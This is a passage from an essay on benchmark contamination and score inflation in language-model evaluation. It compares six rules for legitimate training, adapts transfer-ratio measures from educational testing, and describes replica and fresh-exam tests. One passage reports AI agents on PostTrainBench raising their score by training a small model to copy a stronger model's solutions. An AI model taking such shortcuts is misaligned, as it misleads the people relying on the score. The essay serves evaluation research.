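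Benchmark designers, however, have often invited the practice. Zhang and colleagues recall that before models trained on much of the web, designers generally published a training set with each test, and everyone trained on the training set and evaluated on the test. GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, still comes with about 7,500 training problems in the same style as its test problems. A developer who trains on them is using them as the designers intended, yet this counts as contamination under the distribution rule. The rule also forbids what both developers did in the AIME example, because even the varied collection of contest problems, though less similar to the AIME than the imitations are, consists largely of problems of the same general kind.

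Taken literally, the rule might even forbid pretraining, because a large enough collection of web pages contains examples of almost any task people have thought of testing. Nobody could then say where contamination starts.

HELM's defenders can reply that contamination, in their sense, isn't an accusation. A designer who publishes a training set wants to know how well a model learns from several thousand examples, while HELM was meant to measure what a model can do with a handful. The same GSM8K score can be useful to the designer and worthless for HELM's purpose. This is a good reply, but it drops the claim that the training was illegitimate in itself and objects only to using the score as evidence of few-shot ability.

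### No aiming at the score

When people complain about benchmaxxing, they often mean that the developer was after the score. This view could be called the intent rule: training is legitimate if the developer chose it to build the skill rather than to raise the score. Computer scientists have studied similar behavior in people who adapt to automated decisions, such as borrowers who want a better credit rating. *Strategic Classification* (2015) defines gaming as getting ahead by honest methods that the rules permit but were not meant to permit. That definition depends on the intentions of whoever set the test, while the intent rule depends on the intentions of whoever takes it.

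Its best defense is an argument about incentives. A developer who wants only the score will take the easiest route to it. That route seldom requires the whole skill. So a score that a developer has aimed at probably overstates the skill. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, gives some support for the second premise, arguing that developers eventually find the simplest way to raise any score, and that this has repeatedly turned out to be something other than the ability the benchmark is named after. For example, a model can answer at least half the questions in MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images, without seeing the images. In some multiple-choice tests, a model can pick out the right answer because it looks different from the wrong options, which the writers added artificially.

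But suppose two laboratories train on the same 17,000 contest problems, one because its researchers believe mathematics teaches a model to reason carefully, and the other because its marketing department wants a better AIME score for the next announcement. They use the same starting model, training program and random numbers, so they end up with identical parameters. Under the intent rule, only the first laboratory trained legitimately, but no examiner or customer could tell the two models apart.

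Aiming at a score also doesn't prevent real learning. *Gaming Helps!* (2020), a paper on learning from people's strategic behavior, mentions a student who learns something by studying to raise a test score. Schools give tests partly to encourage this. Companies also have mixed motives. They may have both research and marketing reasons for the same training run, and different employees would explain it differently.

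Motives still matter as evidence when we can see little else. If a company keeps its training data secret, knowing that it cares mainly about rankings is a reason to suspect shortcuts and to trust its next model less. But intent is then only a clue about what the training data contains and what the model learned from it, and it adds nothing once we have the data or good tests of the model.

### The skill and not a quirk

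A different approach is to judge training by what the model learned. Under the content rule, training is legitimate to the extent that it raises the score by teaching the skill people use the benchmark to measure, and illegitimate to the extent that it does so by teaching quirks of the benchmark. The reasoning is that a score stands for a skill, but it can rise either because the model has more of that skill or because it has adapted to the test. A higher score is good news only when the skill has improved, so only learning the skill deserves credit. Popham's curriculum-teaching is based on the same reasoning.

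The rule sensibly treats training on the AIME imitations as partly skill training and partly teaching to the benchmark. The number theory a model learns from them is mathematics, but a habit of guessing whole numbers under 1,000 when stuck is useless on a contest whose answers are fractions.

To apply the rule more widely, somebody has to define what the skill includes. Part of this problem is what testing experts call content validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains that a test has content validity if it covers the full scope of what it measures, rather than only the part that is easy to measure. A good teacher could write down the scope of contest geometry in an afternoon. Nobody has done so for "reasoning", and without such a list people will disagree about which learning is irrelevant to it.

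Answer formats, the standard example of a quirk, are hard to classify because they can also matter outside the benchmark. A model that learns to end with a bare integer where the checking program looks for it has learned no mathematics, but it has learned to follow an instruction exactly, which matters to anyone whose software has to read the model's output. Coding benchmarks may similarly require a model to use a project's existing names, leave unrelated files alone and finish without asking questions. These requirements are all incidental to a test of finding bugs, but a company that hopes to add the change to its product cares a great deal about the names and the unrelated files, and might well prefer a model that asks questions.

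shash42 discusses a harder case. In a benchmark called PostTrainBench, an AI system gets ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model. People interpret the score as a measure of how well AI can automate AI research. In most runs, two of the best systems found worked solutions that a stronger model had written and trained the small model to copy them. shash42 considers this a shortcut, because a laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from. That seems right as a criticism of the usual interpretation. But for a small company that wants a cheap model, copying a stronger one is a standard method, and a system that does it well has exactly the skill the company needs.

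Defenders of the content rule can partly answer this by settling what counts as skill before anybody trains for the test. shash42 suggests that designers imagine a model that has practiced on similar problems until it scores 90%, and ask what it still could not do. The defenders can also borrow Messick's point that removing an obstacle makes a score more accurate. England's Standards and Testing Agency, for example, gives children a practice area to get used to the format of its multiplication check before they take it. On this reading, format practice is fine until all the model's correct answers are marked correct, and any gain after that is suspect.

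Even with a perfect list of skills, no one could simply read off whether number theory or a guessing habit produced a given answer from the second developer's model. The model learned both from the imitations, and both are spread over the same billions of parameters. People usually judge the training by its effects instead, changing the quirk, for instance by rewriting a problem so that its answer is a fraction, and seeing whether the model still solves it.

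### A gain that appears elsewhere

Under the effect rule, training is legitimate if the gain on the benchmark comes with a gain on tasks outside it. People value a benchmark because of those other tasks, so we should judge training by whether it improves the model's performance on them, regardless of how the developer handled the test problems.

The work on automated decisions contains the most exact version of this idea. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, separate effort that improves the thing an evaluator cares about from effort that improves only the visible sign of it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the distinction into a question about cause and effect. Let Y be a person's real skill. They define the improvement that a decision rule produces as

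I = E[Y after people adapt to the rule] − E[Y before],

where E stands for the average over everyone concerned. If I is greater than zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

In their example, a company screens programmers by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The applicants improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the applicants only look better to the company. Better programmers may have contributed more in the past in either case, so the company can't use past records to tell whether it is encouraging applicants to improve. Benchmarks raise the same problem. Good mathematicians do well on the AIME, but we can't tell from this whether training a model for the AIME will make it a good mathematician.

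Miller and colleagues also show that a test that measures only a by-product of a skill can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to get the by-product is to acquire the skill. For example, a correct integer on an answer sheet is a by-product of mathematical skill. Whether testing for it encourages learning mathematics depends on how hard the integer is to get by other means.

Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when an evaluator can make honest effort the best way to score well. Their example is a teacher who grades an exam and homework. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of study raises both scores by 3 points, an hour of cheating on the exam raises only the exam score, by 5, and an hour of looking up homework answers raises only the homework score, also by 5. If only the exam counts, cheating on it earns 5 points an hour and study earns 3. If the teacher adds the two scores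 together, study earns 6 and either kind of cheating still earns 5. But if both kinds of cheating earned 7 points an hour, no weighting of the scores would help, because half an hour of each would raise both scores by 3.5, compared with 3 for an hour of study.

A developer has a similar choice between teaching mathematics broadly and imitating one benchmark after another. Reporting results on many benchmarks instead of one makes broad training more attractive, but only while imitations are hard to produce, and a developer can now have a language model write 17,000 of them.

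*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) applies the effect rule to contamination, proposing to define it by its outcome rather than its cause. One reason given is that rules about training data overlook selection. A developer who trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score has inflated the score without training on anything improper. *ConStat* compares a model's benchmark score with its score on a similar reference test, using other models to adjust for differences in difficulty. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test and 72% on the benchmark. Other models' results suggest that a model with that reference score should get about 37% on the benchmark, so *ConStat* counts the 35-point excess as contamination.

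Comparing a model's new score with what other tests would predict handles one case better than requiring gains on other benchmarks. A model that learns to put its answers where the checking program looks may gain ten points on one benchmark and nothing on any other, although its new score is more accurate than the old one. This training fails if we require gains elsewhere, but it passes the comparison because the new score is no higher than other tests would predict.

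Choosing the reference tests is the more serious problem. Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds: reworded versions of the same problems, new problems in the same style, and a different benchmark for the same task. A model can pass on the reworded problems but fail on the new ones, or pass on the new ones but fail on the different benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues consider that last failure by far the least serious. The third-graders in the district that changed its test would have passed if the reference test had been the parallel form of Test B, and failed if it had been Test C.

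The second developer's gain will probably show up on next year's AIME, but it may be smaller on a contest with a different mix of topics and absent in bookkeeping. The first developer's gain could also disappear if we chose software repair as the outside task. Nearly all training carries over to some tasks, but never to all of them, so almost any developer's training could be judged legitimate or illegitimate depending on which outside tasks we choose. The formal definition doesn't solve this problem because it assumes a single Y has already been chosen. It also doesn't require the real skill to improve as much as the score, so a developer whose score rose by 20 points while the real skill rose by one would still count as having improved.

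Defenders of the effect rule can answer that evaluators should choose the outside tasks before seeing the results, based on what people take the score to mean. If readers take an AIME score as evidence of skill in contest mathematics, other contests are the right comparison and bookkeeping is irrelevant. This answer is convincing, but it means we can't apply the rule until we know what the score is supposed to show.

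### Judging the claim

Under the claim rule, training is legitimate relative to a particular claim if the score is still good evidence for that claim once we know how the developer trained the model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a similar view in the theory of testing. Theorists who follow the psychologist Michael Kane treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test result. On Kane's view, a researcher first has to state the intended conclusion and then list the conditions under which it would follow. Other theorists treat validity as a property of the test itself, such as a thermometer's tendency to go up when it gets warmer.

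Whether training is legitimate depends on which claim we use the score to support. A score is evidence about other tasks only when someone uses it to support a claim about them. The same training can leave one such claim well supported and ruin the evidence for another. In HELM's treatment of T0++, for example, a high score after practice on similar tasks was good evidence that the model could do those tasks but no evidence of few-shot ability.

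The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) takes this to an extreme with a thought experiment about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines that a large team writes down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing and stores them all in a machine. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and prints its next line. The machine passes any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies came from the programmers. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems like a genius until we learn how he does it.

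A similar machine could take the AIME. It would store every problem that fits on half a page, together with the answer, and it would score 100% on every future exam and on any other contest with short problems. It would satisfy the effect rule on any check with short enough problems, but it would violate the source rule as badly as any machine could. Under the claim rule, the verdict would depend on what its owner says about it. The owner could truthfully say that it will answer your contest problem correctly, and the score would support that. But if Block is right, it would be false to say that the machine can reason mathematically, and someone who believed this might expect it to prove a theorem too long for its table.

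*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block by another philosopher, disputes that his conclusion follows. It argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in how it uses language, not in the process inside it. If so, wide enough testing of behavior could always expose a stored table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is closer to Block and holds that benchmark results alone cannot establish competence, so researchers also need evidence about how a model processes information.

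One objection is that such a table could not exist. Block considers an estimate that an hour of conversation allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. That is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but real models have limited storage. No model has room for the answers to all possible contest problems, so one that solves varied problems that are truly new must be doing something other than looking them up. This reasoning fails in a domain small enough for a model to store all the answers.

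The smallest realistic example is a test that English schools give to children of eight or nine. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Multiplication tables check assessment framework* (2018) specifies 25 questions, all taken from the 121 products between 2 × 2 and 12 × 12. Children have six seconds for each question. The agency tried three time limits on 1,124 pupils and chose six seconds because that gives a child time to recall the answer and type it, but not to work it out.

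A school that drills all 121 products trains its pupils on every possible test question and answer. This completely breaks the source rule and the distribution rule, and it also breaks the intent rule if the school held the drills because the check was coming. Nobody minds, since the national curriculum asks children to memorize their tables. The effect rule can't be applied, because there are no other products on which to look for a gain. At least as the agency defines the skill, having the tables memorized is the skill itself.

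In *Multiplication tables check*, which sets out the evidence for the test's validity, the Standards and Testing Agency says that the check does not assess division facts, word problems or the strategies children use. A child with full marks has shown that she remembers the tables, but she may not know how many boxes of 12 she needs for 60 eggs. Memorizing the answers is therefore legitimate preparation if the claim is that she knows her tables, but misleading if the claim is that she understands multiplication. People draw the broader kind of conclusion from AIME results, which is why memorized answers are a scandal there.

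The claim rule has a loophole, because "Our model scored 97% on AIME 2026" is true even if the developer trained on the exam itself. Readers will conclude that the model is good at mathematics, and the developer can say that it never claimed that. A defender of the rule should answer that it covers whatever a reasonable reader would take from the announcement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, proposes that researchers state the intended interpretation, the test conditions and the decision the result will inform before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. If a developer states none of this, readers are entitled to the ordinary interpretation, that the model would do about as well on new problems of the same sort, and a developer who trained on the exam has no grounds for that claim.

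The claim rule is still little help to an engineer who has to choose training data before anyone has written the announcement. The source rule is much more useful then, because following it keeps the ordinary interpretation available. But the claim rule seems the best of the six as an account of legitimacy. The other five are easier to fit into it than the reverse, because overlap, similar problems, motives, quirks and outside performance are all evidence about whether a claim holds.

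The table applies the six rules to five cases. In the harmless leak, test passages entered the training data by accident and the score did not change. The AIME imitations are the ones from the second developer. The published training set is GSM8K's, which the developer used to raise the GSM8K score. The format practice used simple sums, unlike anything on the test, to teach a model where to put its answer. In the last case, a class drilled all 121 products for the multiplication check.

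| Rule | Harmless leak | AIME imitations | Published training set | Format practice | All 121 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Distribution | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Intent | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Content | Allowed | Allowed, apart from guessing habits | Allowed, apart from any tricks of style | Forbidden, unless it only corrects a score that was too low | Allowed |
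| Effect | Allowed, as there was no gain | Allowed if scores on other contests rise too | Allowed if scores on other word problems rise too | Forbidden if we require gains elsewhere | No verdict, as the test covers the whole domain |
| Claim | Allowed, unless the developer says the model had seen none of the text | Allowed for "good at AIME problems", unproven for "good at mathematics" | Allowed for "can learn from these examples", not for few-shot ability | Allowed for claims about mathematics | Allowed for "remembers the tables", not for "understands multiplication" |

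## Measuring how much of a score gain reaches the wider skill

Under the formal version of the effect rule, a developer passes even if the benchmark score rises by 20 points and the real skill by only one. Most gains are probably partly real, so it would help to know how much of a gain is real. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) defines score inflation as a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in students' command of the domain. Applying that definition requires measuring both increases.

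This takes two sets of problems. One is the benchmark. The other is an independent sample of the domain, which means problems that someone drew from the whole domain without regard to the benchmark, and that the developer did not use in training. An evaluator gives both sets to the model before and after the training in question, and calculates:

- benchmark gain = benchmark score after training − benchmark score before
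- domain gain = score on the independent sample after training − score before
- transfer ratio = domain gain ÷ benchmark gain
- score inflation = benchmark gain − domain gain

If both scores rise by 20 points, the transfer ratio is 1 and there is no inflation. If the benchmark score rises by 20 and the other by 5, the ratio is 0.25 and 15 points of the gain are inflation. (Thankaraj and colleagues have proposed an Inflation Score for language models with a similar purpose.)

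### Twenty-five words out of 500

The vocabulary test in Popham's ASCD article is a good first example because its domain is a finite list of 500 words, which the test represents with 25. Suppose a student knows half of the 500, so she scores 50% on average. The table shows the average effect of three ways she could prepare.

| Preparation | New words learned | Test gain | Domain gain | Transfer ratio | Score inflation |
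|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drills the 25 words on the test | 12.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 47.5 |
| Studies until she knows 80% of all 500 | 150 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Drills last year's 25 words, ten of which reappear | 12.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 17.5 |

In the last row, she already knew roughly five of the ten words that reappear, so the drill adds five correct answers, worth 4 points each. She learns as many words as in the first row. The ratio is higher only because fewer of the words she drilled came up. If none had, her test score wouldn't have changed and the ratio couldn't be calculated.

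Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, offered a general account of such cases, which Koretz restated in 2015. They treat a test as a bundle of performance elements. An element is anything that affects how well people do, from knowing a theorem to being used to the layout of the page. Each element has a test weight, which is how sensitive the score is to performance on that element, and an inference weight, which is how much the element matters to the conclusion people want to draw. If we treat both the score and the target as simple weighted averages, then

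score inflation = the sum, over all elements, of (test weight − inference weight) × improvement on that element.

In the vocabulary example, each word is an element with an inference weight of 1/500. The 25 tested words each have a test weight of 1/25, and the other 475 have a test weight of zero. Learning a tested word therefore adds 4 points to the student's score and 0.2 points to her vocabulary, which gives the ratio of 0.05. Learning an untested word adds 0.2 points to her vocabulary and nothing to her score. The score gain overstates her progress on tested words and understates it on untested ones, and these two errors cancel when she studies the whole list evenly.

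According to the formula, scores are inflated only if the test gives some elements more weight than the domain does and improvement is concentrated on those elements. The weights differ on any test that samples a larger domain, so, as Koretz points out, inflation doesn't imply a badly made test.

Reallocation moves effort toward elements with more test weight, while coaching works mainly on elements that affect the score but have no inference weight. An evaluator can detect score inflation from reallocation by testing the neglected topics, but has to test the same topic in a different form to detect inflation from coaching.

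Koretz found that, over five years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test included 12 questions on applying percentages. Eleven of them gave a starting amount and a percentage, and asked either for that percentage of the amount or for the new total after adding or subtracting it. A student could learn to tell the two types apart by words like "total" and "new". She would then appear to have mastered percentages if she were tested on more questions of the same two types, but might not if a question took a different form, such as asking what percentage increase turns 40 into 50.

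### One model, two transfer ratios

Most domains can't be written out as a finite list, and people disagree about what belongs in them. In a hypothetical example, a model trains on problems resembling a short-answer mathematics benchmark, and its score on that benchmark rises from 60% to 90%. Its score rises from 50% to 74% on new short-answer contests from other organizers, and from 5% to 11% on contests that require written proofs.

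The benchmark gain of 30 points can correctly give three different transfer ratios, depending on which wider skill is meant. If the developer claims the model improved at short-answer contest problems, the domain gain is 24 points, the transfer ratio is 0.8 and the inflation is 6 points. If the developer claims it improved at proving things, the domain gain is 6 points, the ratio is 0.2 and the inflation is 24 points. Someone who takes "contest mathematics" to mean both kinds in equal parts would get a ratio of 0.5.

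The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes how such gaps arise as the makers of a large testing program narrow its coverage in four stages. In the first, they define a domain that is typically only part of what they could reasonably assess. Coverage narrows in a similar way from mathematics as a whole to the 30 problems of one year's AIME. Contest mathematics is part of mathematics, short-answer problems are part of contest mathematics, and the AIME's usual topics are part of those. An evaluator can draw the independent sample from any of these levels, and the ratio will usually be lower at wider levels.

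Two exams on the same topic, such as the volume of rectangular prisms, can require different levels of skill. Massachusetts used to give tenth-graders the formula for the volume of a box and generally asked about boxes that were completely full, so students only had to put numbers into the formula. Koretz contrasts this with an end-of-sixth-grade exam in Singapore, which doesn't supply the formula and asks pupils to compare partly filled containers of different sizes. Whether the gap between the two exams counts as score inflation depends on what people think a Massachusetts score means.

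He argues that an official syllabus cannot settle this either. An employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington may hire school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia and expect the same competence from all of them, even though the three had different mathematics standards for years. Similarly, a benchmark's documentation may define its domain narrowly, but if customers read the score as evidence of mathematical ability, an evaluator has to sample from mathematics as a whole to find out whether they are being misled.

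The sample must also stay independent, which is difficult. Exam boards often put a few secret questions into two successive papers to keep the scores comparable. If this year's students do better on the shared questions than last year's did, the board concludes that students have improved and adjusts the scale. But if the gain comes from schools drilling questions of that type, the adjustment builds score inflation into the scale. The standard check looks for individual questions whose results differ from the rest, so it finds nothing when drilling has affected all of them. Benchmark maintainers would make the same mistake if they replaced most of the problems and used the remaining ones to convert new scores to the old scale.

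### Ceilings, scales and noise

Even with the right sample, the ratio can be badly wrong, most simply because one of the tests has a ceiling. Suppose the invented model trains further, and its benchmark score rises from 90% to 98% while its score on new contests rises from 74% to 86%. The ratio is 12 divided by 8, or 1.5, which is above 1 because the benchmark score could rise by only 10 points. A ceiling on the benchmark raises the ratio and hides inflation, while a ceiling on the comparison test lowers the ratio.

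*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on Texas's own school test with gains on NAEP, the federal survey. The gains on the state test were several times larger. Some students seemed to have reached the top of the state test, and without that ceiling its gains would have been larger still.

Unequal difficulty causes a related problem, because a model that can barely start on the comparison problems may learn a good deal before its score on them rises. The 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating its open-ended test on children whose schools had little reason to prepare them for Test B. It then counted only the part of other children's shortfall that exceeded theirs. An evaluator could calibrate a comparison test the same way, using models whose developers had no interest in the benchmark.

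A point on one test may not equal a point on another. In the vocabulary example the points are equal because each one stands for five words, but contest problems have no such unit. Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds, a scale on which going from 5% to 11% is a larger gain than going from 50% to 56%. On that scale, the invented model's transfer ratio is 0.58 for new contests and 0.48 for proofs, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The change of scale removes most of the difference between the two domains, even though the model solved the same problems.

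Klein and colleagues used effect sizes, dividing each change in the average by the standard deviation of students' scores. This works fairly well for fourth-graders, but models have no comparable population, so the spread of scores depends on which models an evaluator includes. The choice of scale matters even in schools. In the 1991 study, the reading gap of four percentile points between Tests B and C disappears when the researchers express the same children's scores in grade equivalents. An evaluator should at least choose the scale before seeing the results and check whether the conclusion holds on another scale.

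The transfer ratio is also noisy. It divides one gain by another, and each gain is the difference between two scores. Education Next's *Sizing Up Test Scores* points out that each of those scores has its own random error. On a set of 30 problems, the standard error is about 9 points for a model that solves 60% of such problems in the long run, and about 7 for one that solves 80%. If each sitting uses fresh problems, the gain of 20 points has a standard error of between 11 and 12. Reducing that error to 3 points would take about 450 problems per sitting. Running the model many times on the same problems helps only partly, because it averages out the randomness in each attempt but not in which problems are in the set.

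The ratio is least reliable when the benchmark gain is small. If the benchmark score rises by 2 points and the comparison test has 30 problems, solving one more of them gives a ratio of 1.7, and solving one fewer gives −1.7. The inflation is −1.3 points in the first case and 5.3 in the second. These figures are just as uncertain, but readers are less likely to mistake them for a dramatic finding, which is a good reason to report inflation in points, with its margin of error, next to any ratio.

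### Adding a control

The calculation so far attributes all of the change between the two tests to the targeted training, but usually a lot else changes too. A developer's new version may have more pretraining, better general data and a higher limit on answer length, all of which could raise both scores.

In Texas, the state test counted toward high-school graduation and teacher evaluations, and politicians spoke of a "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained at least 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, which gives a transfer ratio of at most 0.42. But reading scores were rising across the country. White fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more on NAEP than the national figure, so about 0.05 of their gain would probably have happened anyway.

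Subtracting the national gain from the NAEP gain alone lowers the ratio to at most 0.26. The state-test gain needs the same correction, but nobody outside Texas took that test. If children elsewhere would also have gained 0.05 on it, the ratio is at most 0.31. The correction leaves no NAEP gain for black and Hispanic students. Their uncorrected gain of 0.15 looks better than the white students' result, but it was no more than similar students gained nationally. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas clearly outpaced the country on NAEP, so at least some of the improvement was real, although the gains on the state test were again much larger.

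For a model, the best control is a second model that starts from the same parameters and gets the same training apart from the targeted data. The corrected ratio is then

The share of a benchmark gain that reaches the wider skill can be measured as a ratio: (domain gain of the trained model − domain gain of the control) ÷ (benchmark gain of the trained model − benchmark gain of the control).

Suppose the developer of the invented model trained such a control, with the results in the second row.

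| | Benchmark | New contests | Written proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with targeted data | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Gain of the control | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Difference | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Transfer ratio without the control | | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Transfer ratio with the control | | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The new version is 6 points better at proofs, but the targeted data contributed only one of those points. This correction matters to someone judging the targeted training or deciding whether to repeat it, but not to a customer who wants to know how good the model is.

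Subtracting the control's gains can also raise the ratio. If the control had gained 12 points on the benchmark and only 3 on new contests, the corrected ratio would be 21 divided by 18, or 1.17, and the targeted data would look better than it did in the raw figures. The correction raises the ratio when a smaller share of the control's gain carried over than of the trained model's, and lowers it when a larger share did.

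The comparison also depends on how the control uses the effort that would have gone into training on the targeted data. If the control trains less, the comparison shows what adding that data achieved, but if the same effort goes into other problems, it shows whether the targeted data was a better use of that effort. The two developers from the AIME example are controls for each other in this second sense. Both their scores rose by 20 points, so the difference in benchmark gains is zero and the ratio can't be calculated. Their models should instead be compared on other contests.

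Outsiders can rarely train a control model. They can instead use the trend among other developers' models, as Klein and colleagues used the national trend, but this fails if those developers are preparing for the same benchmark. Koretz describes the same limit in a proposal to mix unfamiliar audit questions into school exams. If the audit questions are added only after schools have adapted to the exam, comparing results can show that scores are more inflated in one school than in another, but not how inflated scores are overall.

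The correlation between models' scores on the benchmark and on other tests is easier to check, but it reveals very little about score inflation. If every model's benchmark score rose by 20 points and no model became any better, that correlation would not change. Koretz reports that in Kentucky, correlations between the state test and an outside test stayed stable while state scores were severely inflated. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in a standard handbook of educational testing, Ho and Polikoff (2025) likewise accept that evidence collected when little depends on a test is inadequate once a lot does.

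Correlations can also mislead because one that holds among individuals may not hold among groups. Klein and colleagues gave extra tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual students, scores on the state mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on an outside mathematics test. Among school averages, where correlations are normally stronger, it was 0.02. School averages on the outside tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. We would expect this pattern if some schools had prepared for the state test much more intensively than others, though 20 unrepresentative schools are not enough to establish that. AI developers may similarly differ in how intensively they prepare for a benchmark. The benchmark could then rank one company's models correctly and still be a poor guide to which company has the best model.

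### Why no ratio is a passing mark

If training is called legitimate when its transfer ratio exceeds a set number, say 0.7, then whether it counts as legitimate depends on the choice of domain, scale and control. The invented model would pass as a solver of short-answer problems before the correction for the control but fail after it, and it would fail as a theorem prover either way.

The ratio would still depend on how much of the domain the test covers. If the vocabulary test had 250 words instead of 25, and the student stole a copy and memorized it, she would learn about 125 new words. Her score would rise by 50 points and her vocabulary by 25, for a ratio of 0.5. That is ten times the ratio for drilling the 25-word test, though stealing the test is, if anything, worse conduct. Format practice that only corrects a score that was too low may have a ratio of zero.

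A ratio of 1 is not always the right standard for honest training, either. Klein and colleagues did not expect gains on the Texas test to match those on NAEP one for one, since the two tests may assess somewhat different skills. A teacher who taught the whole Texas curriculum well might still have produced a ratio below 1. To judge whether 0.8 is low, we would want to know what ratio broad training in the same domain normally produces, and nobody has measured that for most benchmarks.

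A customer should care about the size of the domain gain. A 30-point benchmark gain at a ratio of 0.2 is worth 6 points in the domain, so it serves the customer better than a 4-point gain that carries over fully. But someone choosing between two models needs to know whether their scores are equally inflated. Koretz points out that uniform inflation would not distort rankings of teachers, but his research indicates that inflation varies systematically between schools.

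The ratio is most useful for checking a specific claim. The developer of the invented model might say that it will solve about 30 more of every 100 new short-answer contest problems than the old version did. The true figure is 24, so that claim is somewhat exaggerated. If the developer says that training on short-answer problems taught the model to write proofs, the only evidence is a gain of one percentage point.

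## Tests that separate skill from familiarity with a benchmark

A score alone doesn't show how a model achieved it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by deliberately contaminating models. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that averaged about 27% on six mathematics and science benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Fine-tuning it on worked solutions to problems outside the benchmarks raised the average by about 11 points, to 38.4%. Adding solutions to half of the questions in each benchmark raised it by about another 9, to 47.2%. A Llama model of similar size gained 19 points from the outside problems and 7 from the benchmark solutions.

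Wang and colleagues also tested a small Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by R1. Before they modified it, the model averaged 48.4% on the same six benchmarks. That is about a point away from the contaminated Qwen model's score, so someone comparing the two scores could not tell which model had been trained on half the test.

The effect of a leak also depended on the training stage. In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning and used them only in a short run of reinforcement learning, where the model had to find its own solutions. Its scores did not differ significantly from those of a model that trained on only clean problems in that stage.

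To tell such models apart, an evaluator needs problems that aren't in the benchmark, and has to decide how different to make them. In GSM8K's first test question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the solver has to work out how much she earns. The table gives invented examples of four ways to change this problem.

| Design | Changed problem | Answer |
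|---|---|---|
| Replica | A baker makes five trays of 12 rolls, sells every roll for 50 cents and pays $9 for flour. How much is left? | $21 |
| Rewrite with the same solution | A factory makes 16 valves a day, scraps three, keeps four as spares and sells the rest for $2 each. | $18, as before |
| Changed requirement | The woman with the ducks can sell eggs only in full boxes of four. | $16 |
| Harder successor | She has to plan a month of sales with changing prices and eggs that spoil. | A schedule |

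A test that comes out every year also has a ready-made comparison in its next edition.

### Replicas

The best-known replica is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues built for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Developers routinely quoted GSM8K scores, and many people suspected that the benchmark's questions had leaked into training data. The team paid people to write more than a thousand new word problems without help from language models. They matched these to GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve. At first they kept the new problems private.

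Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the strongest models at the time did about equally well on both. The models most likely to generate GSM8K's exact wording tended to have the largest gaps between their two scores, as we would expect if they had memorized some of it. But that likelihood accounted for only about a third of how much the gap varied from model to model, so memorized questions were probably not the whole cause.

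A lower score on the replica is evidence of memorization only if the replica is no harder than the original. Evaluators can check this by giving both tests to people, or to models trained before the original came out. If those models score the same on both, extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation for a newer model's drop. Evaluators can also mix the two sets and ask people to pick out the new problems. If people can do so easily, the replica differs from the original in some way that might affect scores.

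A model that does equally well on the replica has probably not memorized the benchmark, but it may still have learned its quirks. If GSM8K's word problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, a faithful replica's won't either, and a model can do well on both by using every number it sees. The third-graders in the district that changed its test had the same advantage on the parallel form of Test B. A closer imitation is better for detecting memorized questions but worse for detecting other kinds of familiarity with the benchmark.

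The best models now solve nearly all problems at this level, so testing them on a replica of GSM8K is no longer very informative, but a replica would still be useful for some other models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 80% of GSM8K's test questions with their answers. Its score drops from 91% to 17% if all those questions count as wrong. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of them anyway. An evaluator could use a replica to estimate how many.

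### Next year's exam

A new edition of a yearly contest is like a replica, but someone else pays for it and evaluators needn't worry that its writers had a particular model in mind. The evaluator tests a finished model on an exam released after its training ended and compares the score with its score on earlier exams. The model can't have memorized the new exam, except for the occasional reused problem.

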